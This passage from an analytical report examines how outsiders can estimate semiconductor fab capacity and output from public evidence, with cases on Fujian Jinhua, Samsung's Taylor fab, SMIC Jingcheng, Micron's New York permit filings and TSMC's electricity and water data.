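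Suppliers' statements were much more useful. On 16 November, less than three weeks after the listing, Applied Materials, a major supplier of chipmaking tools, told investors that its sales forecast was weak partly because it could no longer sell to Jinhua.

There were also vague public warnings before the listing. Micron sued Jinhua and UMC in California in December 2017 for allegedly taking its trade secrets, according to the online book *The Fab*. UMC countersued in China, where a court in Fuzhou ruled against Micron in July 2018 (The Register, 2018). The dispute gave an observer reason to widen the range for Jinhua's start date, but no particular reason to expect the fab to lose its tools that October.

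Accounts of the pilot line's last months differ. SemiMedia's *The US ban has caused JHICC operations to stagnate?* (2018) repeated media reports of a complete shutdown, while Bloomberg's sources said that Jinhua planned to continue production. The Financial Times, cited in Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, expected production to end by March 2019, when imported materials would run out. It also reported that more than 200 of UMC's roughly 300 engineers had gone home. Most likely, expansion stopped at once and the pilot line wound down over several months, but none of these reports gives the number of wafers it made in that time.

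Huawei has since reportedly acquired the fab. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* attributes this claim to a presentation by the US Semiconductor Industry Association. It describes the fab as able to make ordinary memory chips but gives no wafer count. An analyst estimating the current figure therefore has only the 2018 figure of 5,000 wafers a month to start from. The number could now be lower, or much higher if the owner has added Chinese tools.

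### Samsung in Taylor: tools that waited for customers

Low yields and the lack of a major customer reportedly held up Samsung's fab in Taylor, rather than export controls or a lack of money. Construction of the $17 billion plant began in 2022, and Samsung first planned to open it in the second half of 2024. Around September 2024, according to TechPowerUp, the company temporarily withdrew workers from the site because too few of its 2 nm chips worked. Reuters' *Samsung delays taking deliveries of ASML chip gear* (2024) reported in October that Samsung had postponed deliveries from ASML because it had no major customer for the fab. Samsung was also holding back orders from other suppliers, who sent their staff home. According to Data Center Dynamics, the ASML machines had been due earlier that year and cost around $200 million each.

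Construction continued, and the building was 91.8% complete in March 2025, according to documents from Samsung C&T, the group's construction company, cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Texas Fab Launch Amid Client Shortage* (2025). It would have looked almost ready from above, but the percentage does not include tools. Samsung also changed the planned process node from 4 nm to 2 nm during construction, according to Engadget's *Samsung's Texas chip plant is reportedly delayed due to lack of customers*.

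By mid-2025, an observer had two good warnings: a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, and a May filing to South Korea's financial regulator that moved the construction deadline from April 2024 to the end of October 2025. The filing confirmed the delay independently of the suppliers, but it did not show whether customers were the problem.

Tesla became a major customer of the fab in 2025 with a $16.5 billion order for chips. Since then, several headlines have overstated the fab's progress. In July 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reported on a LinkedIn post in which a Samsung engineer announced a tape-out, meaning that the design was finished and ready for manufacturing. The engineer later deleted the post. In September, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that production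 was already under way. In November, however, *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung was still installing and testing tools. The September report may refer to early test wafers or may be wrong, so it is not good evidence of commercial output.

Evidence from late 2026 fits a fab that is close to starting. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) reports that Samsung is recruiting engineers for etching, metallisation and ion implantation, along with instructors for new staff. These steps happen inside the cleanroom, so the postings are better evidence of a production line than general hiring would be. As of 4 December, Samsung planned to start operating the fab by the end of the year and reach full-scale production in early 2027 (EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*).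 In its October earnings call, Samsung listed the opening among its measures to meet demand in 2027, when it expects orders for its advanced nodes to exceed its capacity (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*).

The number of wafers remains unknown. Customers have reserved all of the fab's planned capacity, but EconoTimes doesn't give that capacity in wafers. Samsung's accounts may eventually help date the start of commercial output, because the company will begin to depreciate the equipment when it delivers the first chips. However, one fab's depreciation could be hard to pick out of company-wide totals.

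Suppliers are also giving early signals about the second Taylor fab, but these are encouraging. *Samsung steps up Taylor Fab 2 preparations as foundry capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Samsung had asked toolmakers to complete safety groundwork months before construction. Samsung is aiming for mass production there in 2030.

### SMIC's Jingcheng fab: a delay of months

A missed date can also mean only a delay. In early 2023 SMIC postponed volume production at Jingcheng, its new fab near Beijing, by one or two quarters because "bottleneck equipment" was late. The fab was designed for at least 100,000 wafer starts per month, and pilot production had begun, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Largest Chipmaker Delays New Fab, Sanctions Likely Root Cause*. The cause is less certain than that headline suggests. New US export rules may have held up American tools, but SMIC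 also wanted to buy 30–40% of the fab's tools from Chinese companies, which may have delivered late.

SMIC's statement was useful because it identified equipment as the problem and gave a new schedule. But owners have a reason to present a serious stall as a short delay, and HSMC's chairwoman assured employees that money would never be a problem. The pilot production at Jingcheng, which required a working set of tools, is therefore stronger evidence than the promised date.

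### How much to discount a shell

An analyst who has evidence only of a fab's shell should put its installed capacity at zero, whatever the planned figure. This applies to healthy projects too, such as TSMC's second Phoenix fab when its structure was finished. The estimate should stay at zero even if a single well-publicized machine has arrived.

Once several kinds of tools are in place, the estimate can rise above zero, but it may stay far below the plan. Jinhua's pilot line reached 8% of planned capacity. The same share at Jingcheng would have been about 8,000 wafers a month, but there is no reason to think two companies would build pilot lines in the same proportion. Until a supplier or the owner provides better figures, capacity could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full planned amount.

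Floor area won't narrow that range. Jinhua planned to make 60,000 wafers a month in 274,000 square metres. At the same ratio, HSMC's first phase, which never made any wafers, would have had a capacity of about 85,000 a month, nearly three times what the company promised for its 14 nm line.

Forecasts need a different discount, based on the chance that the tools will arrive. Suppose a shell is meant for 30,000 wafer starts per month, and an analyst sees a two-in-three chance that the owner will equip it fully within three years. The expected capacity is then at least 20,000. This average is useful for adding up dozens of fabs, but any one of them may well end up with either nothing or close to 30,000. For a single fab, it is better to give both outcomes and name the evidence needed to tell them apart, such as a cleanroom contractor's accounts or deliveries from several toolmakers.

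The two-in-three chance is invented, and these three cases can't be used to estimate the real one because they were chosen for having gone wrong. Samsung's fab may also turn out to be only two years late. Longer lists of failures have the same flaw. The South China Morning Post counted more than ten government-sponsored Chinese chip projects that had reportedly gone bust within two years, and TrendForce's *China’s Final 12-Inch Fab AMS Collapses* (2025) reported another in Jiangsu. Such lists leave out successes, including the memory maker Yangtze Memory, also in Wuhan, and may include projects that never had a finished shell. To calculate a failure rate, an analyst would have to list every fab whose shell was complete by a certain year and check how many had production tools some years later. Archived satellite images could supply much of the list, but checking for tools would require documents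 for each fab.

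## Micron in New York: cleanroom area, power and water in permit filings

The building size, cleanroom area and promised wafer output are all public for the memory fabs that Micron plans in Clay, New York. For the fabs in Wuhan and Jinjiang, outsiders knew the promised output and roughly how big the buildings were, but not how much of the floor was cleanroom. Micron applied for federal money under the CHIPS Act, a US law that subsidises chip factories, so the government had to publish an environmental impact statement, a review of what the project would build, consume and discharge. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) lets an analyst test how well floor area predicts capacity.

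### What the impact statement discloses

Micron plans four identical DRAM fabs on a site of 1,377 acres, or about 5.6 square kilometres. The table gives the department's area figures converted to square metres.

| Item | Each fab | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| Fab footprint | 111,500 m² | 446,000 m² |
| Cleanroom inside the fab | 55,700 m² | 223,000 m² |
| Cleanroom for testing, in a separate building | 7,900 m² | 31,600 m² |
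| Central utility building | 41,000 m² | 164,000 m² |
| Electrical yard and substation | 16,300 m² | 65,000 m² |
| Gas yard | 42,300 m² | 169,000 m² |
| Wafers made per week | 13,000 | 52,000 |
| Employees | At least 2,000 in manufacturing | 9,005 in all |

The wafer figures are public because the department had to explain why it was supporting such a large campus. Micron forecast the demand for memory, worked out how many wafers would meet its share, and derived the cleanroom space from that. The department accepted the result and rejected campuses of two or three fabs as uneconomic. The 52,000 wafers a week are therefore capacity planned for 2045, and the figure also supported Micron's case for a subsidy. The subsidy helps pay for only the first two fabs, so the other two are less certain.

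Each fab would have its own 345-kilovolt substation, fed from an existing substation across the railway. The department expects a significant effect on electricity demand in the local grid zone, where customers used 14,693 gigawatt-hours in 2023. Satellite images would show the new transformers but not the cables that feed them, which Micron's supplier plans to bury.

WRVO (2023) reported that Micron expected to draw 48 million gallons of water a day from Lake Ontario and to produce up to 20 million gallons of wastewater. The local water authority supplies about 36 million gallons a day to its existing customers and can deliver about 77 million, so it could not currently meet both demands. It plans to expand in two phases, the second for the third and fourth fabs. Analysts can use the authority's construction records to check Micron's plans independently. If the second phase never goes ahead,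 Micron will struggle to run four fabs at the planned rate.

The gas yards would separate nitrogen, oxygen and argon from the air in columns 170 feet tall. The fabs would typically be 148 feet tall, so the columns should stand out by their shadows. Making these gases on site also means fewer lorries for analysts to count as a sign of activity. Analysts could tell from hiring that Micron was staffing a fab, but not how many wafers each shift processed, because four of the five shifts would keep each fab running day and night.

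The draft also contains a schedule.

| Fab | Work on the shell starts | Ready for tools | Operations start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2028 | First quarter of 2029 |
| Second | Third quarter of 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Fourth quarter of 2030 |
| Third | Third quarter of 2033 | Third quarter of 2035 | Fourth quarter of 2035 |
| Fourth | Second quarter of 2039 | Second quarter of 2041 | Third quarter of 2041 |

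These dates leave 6 to 12 months between tool move-in and operations at the first fab, and less than six months at the others. TSMC's first Phoenix fab took 22 to 25 months to go from tool move-in to volume production, so "operations" in Clay probably means the first wafers. The department doesn't expect full output until 2045, about four years after the last building is finished. It also expects the foundations, shell and other exterior work to take only about a year per fab, so most of the progress between these dates would happen indoors.

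### Why many filed figures are upper limits, and how they change

Permit figures tend to be high because of how applicants calculate them. For an air permit, a company works out the plant's "potential to emit", the most the plant could release at full capacity. For a boiler, this usually means assuming full load all year, unless the permit sets a lower limit. The company also has a reason to request higher limits than it expects to need, since exceeding a limit is a violation and changing a permit takes time.

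Understating a project's effects also carries a legal risk, because opponents can challenge an environmental review in court. In their *Verified Petition* (2026), the campaign group Jobs to Move America and a local association asked a New York court to annul the county agency's adoption of Micron's final impact statement.

But not every figure in an impact statement is a maximum. The department estimates Micron's peak natural gas use but its average fresh water use. An analyst who treated both as upper limits would underestimate how much water the campus might use on a busy day.

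Early estimates of a fab's water use can be far too low. In 2021 the county projected that a hypothetical chip plant on the Clay site would need 5 million gallons a day, according to the New York Rural Water Association. That plant would have employed 4,000 people, less than half of Micron's planned workforce, so part of the later increase came from a bigger project. But Micron's own estimate also rose, from about 20 million gallons a day when it announced its $100 billion campus to 48 million by August 2023, according to WRVO's *Micron estimates needing up to 48 million gallons of water a day* (2023).

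At 52,000 wafers a week, Micron's first water figure comes to about 2,700 gallons per wafer and its second to about 6,500. An analyst who used the first figure to estimate the output of a similar fab elsewhere from its water use would have overestimated that output by a factor of 2.4.

The final statement, published on 7 November 2025, included a "potential revised" construction schedule, but its main text still gave 2029 and 2030 for the first two fabs, according to Cleanroom Technology's *Construction delayed for $100bn semiconductor fabrication plant in New York*. NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act* lists the revised schedule among the contents of an appendix.

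The length of the delay depends on which original date is used. Construction Dive reported that the first fab's opening had moved from 2028 to 2030, but the draft had put the start of operations in the first quarter of 2029. The 2028 date may come from another passage of the draft, which has Micron making 13,000 wafers a week "starting in 2028". Micron explained the change by citing how long other companies had taken to build fabs on new US sites. The Chinese broker, using satellite images, reported the first concrete in New York in August 2026, which is consistent with a late start.

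The draft describes eight buildings for hazardous materials, each with a footprint of 525,000 square feet, but gives their total as 2.1 million. Eight buildings of that size would cover 4.2 million. The total is right if 525,000 square feet is the footprint of each pair. Satellite images will show which footprint is correct once the buildings are up.

Companies can also keep parts of a filing from the public. In July 2025 Micron's consultants sent the state more information for its air permit. The public copy of Trinity Consultants' *PSD/NNSR Air Permit Application 2 for the Proposed Air Permit Project* (2025) is labeled "non-confidential version", so the regulator presumably holds a fuller one. Under the US Clean Air Act, companies cannot keep emission data secret, but they can ask regulators to protect trade secrets. For a chipmaker, the obvious candidates are process recipes, the number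 of each type of tool, and production rates.

An analyst can sometimes find a protected number in another document about the same project. Micron's planned wafer output, for example, is in the impact statement's chapter on why the project was needed, which someone looking for emissions or water use might skip. Other documents to search include the nine environmental permits that New York State issued for the site, according to ConstructConnect.

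### How much cleanroom a wafer needs

The Clay campus would have 223,000 square metres of cleanroom in its fabs and make 52,000 wafers a week. That is about 225,000 wafers a month, or almost exactly one square metre of cleanroom per monthly wafer. The department's wafer figure appears to count finished wafers. Micron would have to start slightly more, so the cleanroom area per wafer start would be a little lower.

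One fab isn't enough to establish a rule, and companies often publish only the cleanroom area or only the capacity, so the other three rows in the table below rest on estimates. The published areas for Fujian Jinhua and Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC) cover whole buildings. Micron's new fab in Boise, Idaho, provides a rough ratio for converting them to cleanroom area. According to ENR's *Pulse* (2023), the Boise fab has 4.85 million square feet of floor on four storeys, of which 600,000, or about an eighth, are cleanroom.

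TSMC reportedly plans to make an average of at least 17,000 wafers a month per fab at its Phoenix site. In an appendix to the Clay statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce puts the cleanroom of a viable logic fab (one that makes processors rather than memory) at about 300,000 square feet, half the size of a typical memory fab's. In the table, each TSMC cleanroom is assumed to be about 300,000 square feet.

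| Fab | Chips | Planned wafers per month | Cleanroom | Cleanroom per monthly wafer | Source of the cleanroom area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Clay (four fabs) | Memory | 225,000 | 223,000 m² | 1.0 m² | Published |
| Jinhua, Jinjiang | Memory | 60,000 | 34,000 m² | 0.6 m² | An eighth of the main fab |
| HSMC, Wuhan (first phase) | Logic | 30,000 | 49,000 m² | 1.6 m² | An eighth of two buildings, one of them for research |
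| TSMC, Phoenix (average fab) | Logic | 17,000 | 28,000 m² | 1.7 m² | Assumed from the size of a viable logic fab |

The ratios differ by a factor of almost three. Memory appears to need less space per wafer than logic, but the evidence is weak. HSMC never made a chip, and its floor area includes a research building. TSMC may well have larger cleanrooms than the table assumes, and its capacity figure is a minimum. The two logic rows probably match so closely by coincidence. Only Micron's ratio comes from two published figures, and it is for a planned fab.

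There are physical reasons for the ratio to vary, because each tool takes up floor space and can handle only a limited number of wafer visits a month. Roughly:

cleanroom per monthly wafer = (tool visits per wafer × floor area per tool) ÷ (visits one tool can handle per month × share of the floor that holds production tools)

Suppose each wafer makes 1,000 visits to production tools, each tool handles 40,000 visits a month and takes up 20 square metres including the space around it, and the tools and that space fill half the cleanroom. The fab then needs one square metre of cleanroom for each wafer it processes per month. These inputs are invented, and the calculation treats all tools as identical. Doubling the visits per wafer, or halving the share of the cleanroom filled by tools and the space around them, would double the area needed per wafer.

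Newer nodes usually require more tool visits per wafer, which increases the cleanroom area needed. The department notes that area per wafer is also rising because advanced DRAM requires larger and more sophisticated tools. This casts some doubt on Micron's plan, under which the campus would make as many wafers per square metre in 2045 as the first fab makes at the start. Faster tools could offset this, but the round multiple of four looks more like a planning assumption than an engineering calculation.

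Clay's four testing buildings would contain 31,600 square metres of cleanroom with no production tools, used to check finished chips rather than start wafers. Including this space would raise Micron's ratio from 1.0 to about 1.1. A research line has a similar effect because it takes up tools and floor space but makes few wafers for sale.

A cleanroom can also be partly empty because its owner is waiting for tools or for demand. If the draft schedule held, satellite images in 2042 would show four finished fabs in Clay, but Micron would still be installing tools in the newest. Multiplying the floor area by the ratio would therefore give the capacity planned for 2045, which would be higher than the capacity installed in 2042.

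### From a roof in an image to a cleanroom

A fab's roof is easy to measure in satellite images. If a Clay fab were square, each side would be about 334 metres long. Measuring both the length and the width one pixel too long would overstate the area by about 2% at 3-metre resolution, and by less than 0.2% at 30 centimetres. Choosing the wrong roofs is a bigger risk. Mistaking the central utility building for part of the fab would add 37% to the area. Micron also plans to connect the fabs, so it may be hard to tell where one ends and the next begins.

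The largest error in estimating cleanroom area from roof area comes from counting every storey as cleanroom. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* describes a four-storey building with the same footprint and cleanroom area as each of the Clay fabs. Multiplying its roof area by four gives about 446,000 square metres, eight times the real cleanroom area. The roof area alone is still twice the real figure.

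Halving the roof area gives the right cleanroom area for Micron but not necessarily for other companies. Intel's published figures, a cleanroom the size of four football fields in a building of at least 250,000 square feet, imply that cleanroom takes up as much as 92% of the building. Some of this difference may come from what each company counts as cleanroom. Micron lists 290,000 square feet of "clean room support space" separately for each Clay fab. Including it would have made the published cleanroom area almost 50% larger.

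These ranges show how precisely capacity can be estimated from roof area. An unlabelled building the size of a Clay fab, with one cleanroom floor covering between 50% and 92% of the footprint, would have 56,000 to 103,000 square metres of cleanroom. At 0.6 to 1.7 square metres per monthly wafer, its planned capacity would be between 33,000 and 171,000 wafers a month. That range includes the planned capacity of each Clay fab, about 56,000 wafers a month, but its upper limit is about five times its lower limit.

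If the analyst knew that the building was a memory fab, the two memory ratios alone would give a range of about 56,000 to 171,000. But some memory makers stack one cleanroom above another, and if the analyst could not rule that out, the top of the range would double to more than 340,000. Archived photographs from before the building was enclosed might show a second heavy floor. A filing that gave the cleanroom area would remove the doubt about floors, leaving only the ratio uncertain.

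### What air permits and emission registers add

Air permits describe much of the equipment outside the cleanroom. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Micron New York Semiconductor Manufacturing* lists boilers, emergency generators, cooling towers, storage tanks and a wastewater treatment plant. If the permit application gives the number of units, an analyst can count cooling towers or generators in an image and work out how much of the planned equipment is in place. The list covers two fabs and the impact statement covers four, so dividing the permitted emissions by the wafer output of the whole campus would understate emissions per wafer by about half.

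Permits limit what a plant may release, and emission registers record what its owner reports releasing. Under the US Toxics Release Inventory, larger industrial plants report each year how much of each listed chemical they released to air, water and land or sent elsewhere for treatment. In principle, these reports could show a fab's activity after it opens. If a fab with unchanged exhaust-cleaning equipment released twice as much of a process chemical as the year before, it probably processed more wafers.

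In *ForgetMeNot*, Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the inventory to production by estimating emissions of fluorinated compounds, which fabs use to etch wafers and clean tool chambers. To find out how much a particular fab uses, they took its reported releases, subtracted the average for the surrounding 10 miles, and combined the result with public figures for the number and type of chips the fab made. For each source of emissions, such as etching, their model multiplies the number of wafers by the gas used per wafer, the share of gas that escapes capture, and the gas's warming effect.

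An analyst who wanted to estimate wafers would have to run this calculation backwards:

wafers = emissions ÷ (gas used per wafer × share that escapes × warming effect)

The weakest part of the estimate is the share of gas that escapes. Basu Roy and colleagues assume that an advanced fab captures about 90% of the gas, so 10% escapes. If the fab captured 95%, only 5% would escape, and the same emissions would mean twice as many wafers. An outside observer could easily miss that difference, and a company could go from 90% to 95% by installing better equipment.

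Gas use per wafer also varies. In the model, going from 14 nm to 7 nm requires about 41% more etching steps. Using extreme ultraviolet lithography, which can draw fine patterns in fewer steps, then cuts gas use by 20%. The analyst would therefore need to know the process node and lithography type before starting, and these are often what an outsider is trying to find out.

Basu Roy and colleagues report that their model comes within 5% of real emissions at several fabs. They used the same inventory to set the model's parameters and to check its results, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than a check against independent data would be. The number of chips was also an input, so the check doesn't show that it can be estimated from emissions. One of the test cases was an AMD processor made in Dresden, although elsewhere the paper describes AMD as outsourcing its production to TSMC.

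Anyone using the model to count wafers at Intel's Oregon fab would also get about four times too many for a given number of chips. The calculation assumes wafers 150 mm across, but Intel makes its advanced processors on 300 mm wafers, which have four times the area. Subtracting nearby emissions is doubtful too, because the inventory contains the releases each plant reports, not pollution measured in the air. The subtraction could therefore remove part of the fab's own emissions. For fluorinated gases, a separate EPA greenhouse gas programme is probably a better source, and Basu Roy and colleagues use it for their national totals.

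Emission registers are more useful for following one fab over several years, because some of the unknowns then stay roughly constant. An analyst would still need to check the permits for new exhaust equipment and the company's filings for a change of node, since either could change emissions even if the number of wafers stayed the same.

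## TSMC in Taiwan: whether electricity and water use reveal wafer output

Every wafer takes electricity and water to make, and utilities meter both, so utility records might track wafer output better than a building's size does. TSMC is a good company to test this on because it publishes its yearly electricity use, water use and wafer shipments.

Most of the electricity and water figures below come from *A Practitioner of Green Power*, the environment chapter of TSMC's 2025 sustainability report. The 2020 electricity figure comes from the chapter's previous edition. The wafer shipment figures come from TSMC's *Operational Highlights*, *2025 Sustainability Report* and yearly summaries for investors. TSMC converts smaller wafers into 12-inch (300 mm) equivalents.

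| Year | Wafers shipped (millions) | Electricity (GWh) | Electricity per wafer (kWh) | Tap water (million m³) | Tap water per wafer (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10.1 | About 13,500 | About 1,340 | No figure found | – |
| 2020 | 12.4 | 16,060 | 1,300 | 70.6 (Taiwan only) | 5.7 |
| 2021 | 14.2 | 18,080 | 1,270 | 82.8 | 5.8 |
| 2022 | 15.3 | 21,080 | 1,380 | 104.6 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 12.0 | 23,220 | 1,930 | 101.0 | 8.4 |
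| 2024 | 12.5–14.4 (estimate) | 25,550 | 1,770–2,040 | 109.2 | 7.6–8.7 |
| 2025 | 15 | 28,770 | 1,920 | 127.1 | 8.5 |

Two of the early figures depend on *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2022), which puts TSMC's water use in Taiwan at 70.6 million cubic metres in 2020. It also gives TSMC's renewable electricity there as 918 GWh, or 6.8% of the total in 2019. If both numbers are for the same year, the total was about 13,500 GWh. The wafer range for 2024 is estimated from the number of layers TSMC processed. The company's totals include its fabs abroad, but Taiwan accounted for about 90% of the electricity in 2025.

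TSMC shipped 10.1 million wafers in 2019. By 2022, its shipments had grown by about half and its electricity use by slightly more. From those years alone, an analyst might have concluded that electricity use was a good guide to output.

### What happened when shipments fell

Demand for chips dropped in 2023, and TSMC's shipments fell by a fifth, but the company kept adding capacity. It produced 11 to 12 million wafers in fabs that could have made 16 to 17 million, so utilisation was between 65% and 75%. The fabs had run almost full the year before.

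| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers shipped | 15.3 million | 12.0 million | −21% |
| Yearly capacity | 15–16 million wafers | 16–17 million wafers | About +6% |
| Electricity | 21,080 GWh | 23,220 GWh | +10% |
| Tap water | 104.6 million m³ | 101.0 million m³ | −3% |
| All water withdrawn | 104.7 million m³ | 113.6 million m³ | +9% |
| Wastewater discharged | 70.9 million m³ | 76.0 million m³ | +7% |
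| Direct greenhouse gas emissions | 2.02 million tonnes | 1.60 million tonnes | −21% |

Electricity use rose by 10% even though shipments fell. An analyst who divided the 2023 electricity figure by the previous year's 1,380 kWh per wafer would have estimated an output of 16.8 million wafers. That is 40% above actual output, but it would have been a correct estimate of TSMC's capacity.

TSMC's *Sustainability Accounting Standards Board Index* lists "total production" of about 15, 16 and 17 million wafers for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 figure matches TSMC's capacity and is far above the 12 million wafers it shipped that year. Anyone who compared electricity use with this column would have seen the two rise together, and could have mistaken that for confirmation that electricity use reveals wafer output.

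### Why electricity use kept rising

Much of a fab's electricity goes to equipment that runs regardless of how many wafers are being processed. This includes the cleanroom's fans and chillers and many idle tools, which keep their pumps and heaters on so they can restart quickly. TSMC also used to keep the backups for its electric scrubbers, which destroy exhaust gases, at 700–1,000 °C in case the main units failed. By 2025 it had fitted 2,444 units with a sleep mode, which saved 85 GWh, about 0.3% of its electricity. It is still studying whether similar modes are feasible for production tools.

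In its 2024 report, TSMC said the carbon footprint per wafer at its older nodes had risen since 2020, mainly because the 2023 downturn left its fabs less busy than expected. Part of the increase came from TSMC counting more raw materials than before.

A constant load explains why electricity use did not fall, but it can't fully explain the increase. Even if none of TSMC's electricity use had depended on output, it should have grown only as fast as capacity, by about 6%. The rest of the increase probably came from newer fabs, which use more electricity per wafer of capacity, and from fabs that were running tools before they had wafers to sell.

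The average wafer had slightly fewer mask layers in 2023 than in 2022, so the other usual explanation, that more complicated chips needed more layers, does not account for that year's rise in electricity use per wafer. Each pattern that a lithography machine projects onto a wafer requires its own mask, and TSMC reports electricity use per mask layer. Dividing its total electricity use by that figure gives the number of layers it processed, which was 761 million in 2022 and 573 million in 2023. This works out to about 50 layers per wafer in 2022 and 48 in 2023.

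Each layer may have needed more electricity. Extreme ultraviolet lithography saves steps, but Roussilhe and colleagues, citing TSMC, report that it uses more than ten times as much energy as the older deep ultraviolet method. A fab that switches to it could process fewer layers per wafer and still use more electricity.

Over a longer period, the number of layers per wafer rose, reaching about 55 in 2025, as chips at 7 nm and below grew from 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2020 to 74%. The company's carbon figures suggest that electricity use per wafer depends heavily on the node, since most of its manufacturing emissions come from electricity. A wafer in the 16–90 nm group has a footprint of roughly 700 to 1,200 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the highest figure for an advanced node is 5,793 kg.

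TSMC used almost the same amount of electricity per wafer in 2025 as in 2023. In 2023, idle capacity raised the figure. By 2025, the fabs were shipping many more wafers and electricity per layer had fallen from 40.5 to 34.7 kWh, but each wafer had more layers. An outsider who saw only total electricity use could not have told these two situations apart.

Looking at a single node removes only some of this variation. In the sixth year of 5 nm production, TSMC processed 1.8 times as many layers per kilowatt-hour as in the first year, but in one of the years between, the figure was no higher than in the first year.

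### What a power reading shows about capacity and utilisation

Electricity use is a much better guide to installed capacity than to utilisation. Using the midpoints of TSMC's capacity ranges, electricity per wafer of capacity rose by only about 3% in 2023, while electricity per wafer shipped rose by 40%. The reason is easiest to see if a fab's use is split into two parts:

electricity = constant load + (extra electricity per wafer × wafers processed)

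Suppose the constant load makes up 80% of a fab's electricity use at full capacity. Cutting production to 60% of capacity would then reduce electricity use by only 8%. If an analyst's power figure were off by 5% of the full load, the utilisation estimate would be off by 25 percentage points. With a constant load of 50%, the same error would put the estimate off by 10 points. Both shares are hypothetical, and analysts can't calculate the real one from TSMC's totals because the company's capacity and mix of nodes changed at the same time as its output.

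Power use can also change for reasons unrelated to wafer output. TSMC's new energy-saving measures in 2025 saved about 900 GWh a year, or 3% of its electricity. If 80% of a fab's load were constant, a 3% saving could look like a 15-percentage-point fall in utilisation.

Even to estimate a fab's capacity from its electricity use, an analyst needs to know how much electricity a similar fab uses per wafer. NIST expects each of TSMC's first three Phoenix fabs to draw about 119 megawatts at full production. At TSMC's 2025 average of 1,920 kWh per wafer, that would supply about 45,000 wafers a month. The company's reported plan for Phoenix averages at least 17,000 wafers a month per fab, which implies up to 5,100 kWh per wafer. The true figure may be lower because the planned output is a minimum, but a figure above TSMC's average makes sense because Phoenix makes only advanced chips, while the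 average includes wafers from much older fabs.

Several years of electricity readings from a single fab would be the most useful data. A jump from a few megawatts to tens of megawatts would show that the owner had switched on the cleanroom, and a later climb would suggest that it was installing more tools. A permit can't replace these readings because it gives only the maximum load. A reading close to zero is the easiest to interpret, since a cleanroom can't make chips without power.

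### A study that found a strong correlation

Roussilhe and colleagues concluded that resource use and production in Taiwan were strongly correlated. They searched industry directories for makers of electronic components and found 60 companies. Only about half published environmental data, 20 gave figures specific to Taiwan, and 16 had usable data. The sample includes makers of LEDs, other optical components and blank wafers as well as chipmakers.

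The researchers compiled figures for energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and water use from 2015 to 2020 from the companies' reports. Electricity use grew by 8.9% a year, emissions by 7.5% and water use by 6.1%. They then plotted these totals alongside the government's count of chips made in Taiwan, setting every series to 100 in 2016. The curves rose in much the same way.

This is weak evidence that electricity use can measure output. It rests on only six yearly data points, and the main text gives no correlation coefficient. Almost any two things that grew steadily in Taiwan during those years would have looked correlated. The period includes no downturn like the one in 2023, when TSMC's electricity use and shipments moved in opposite directions. The production figure counts chips, so it can rise without any more wafers if the chips get smaller.

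TSMC accounted for about half of the sample's resource use and all of its growth in water use. TSMC's water consumption rose by 108%, while the memory maker Winbond cut its own by 48%. Roussilhe and colleagues were studying pollution and climate policy, for which total electricity use matters whatever its cause. They acknowledge that they could not tell how much of TSMC's increase came from production volume and how much from new technology or changes in yield.

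### Water and recycling

TSMC withdrew 9% more water in total in 2023 than in 2022, but its tap water use fell by 3% because it got more of its water from other sources. Almost all of its water came from the tap in 2022. In 2023, about 12.6 million cubic metres came from elsewhere, probably mostly treated wastewater supplied by outside plants. The fall in tap water use is therefore not evidence of lower wafer output.

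Water use tracks wafer output even less closely when recycled water is included. TSMC reused 215.7 million cubic metres in 2022 and 286.4 million in 2023. The total flow through its equipment, which is withdrawals plus reused water and counts the same water each time it is used, rose by 25% while shipments fell by 21%. Some of the increase may come from better recycling systems, which reuse water that the fabs would otherwise have discharged.

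Unclear definitions also make water figures hard to interpret. TSMC says it consumed 98 million cubic metres of water in 2022, but it withdrew 104.7 million and discharged 70.9 million. Under the usual definition, withdrawal minus discharge, it consumed about 34 million. Roussilhe and colleagues had the same difficulty with other companies' reports, which rarely made clear whether the water was tap or recycled.

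New fabs use a lot of water before they sell much. In 2025, fabs that TSMC described as still in "pre-production qualification" used about a fifth of its tap water. Excluding them lowers its water use per mask layer from 153.3 to 122.3 litres. A drop that large means either that those fabs produced almost no layers or that TSMC subtracted their water but not their layers. The second explanation is quite possible, because the excluded fabs include the first Phoenix fab, which was already in volume production. It would make the older fabs look more efficient than they were.

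An estimate of wafer output based on water use could be far off for Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, southern Taiwan. TSMC used 19,000 cubic metres of water a day at the Nanzih science park, where the fab stands. At the company's average water use per wafer in 2025, that would be enough for about 68,000 wafers a month. TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips that year, but it still counted Fab 22 as pre-production, so the fab was almost certainly making far fewer. From 2026, a nearby plant is due to supply Fab 22 with 25,500 cubic metres of reclaimed water a day, so the fab's tap water use could fall sharply while its output rises.

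Water use per wafer at one company is also not a reliable guide to water use per wafer at another. Micron's plans for New York imply about 6,500 gallons (25 cubic metres) per wafer, roughly three times TSMC's 2025 figure for tap water.

### Process gases followed output more closely

Direct greenhouse gas emissions were the one measure that fell in line with shipments in 2023, with both dropping by 21%. These emissions include fluorinated process gases, which idle tools use little of. Applying the 2022 ratio of about 132 kg per wafer to the 2023 emissions gives an estimate of 12.1 million wafers, almost exactly the number shipped.

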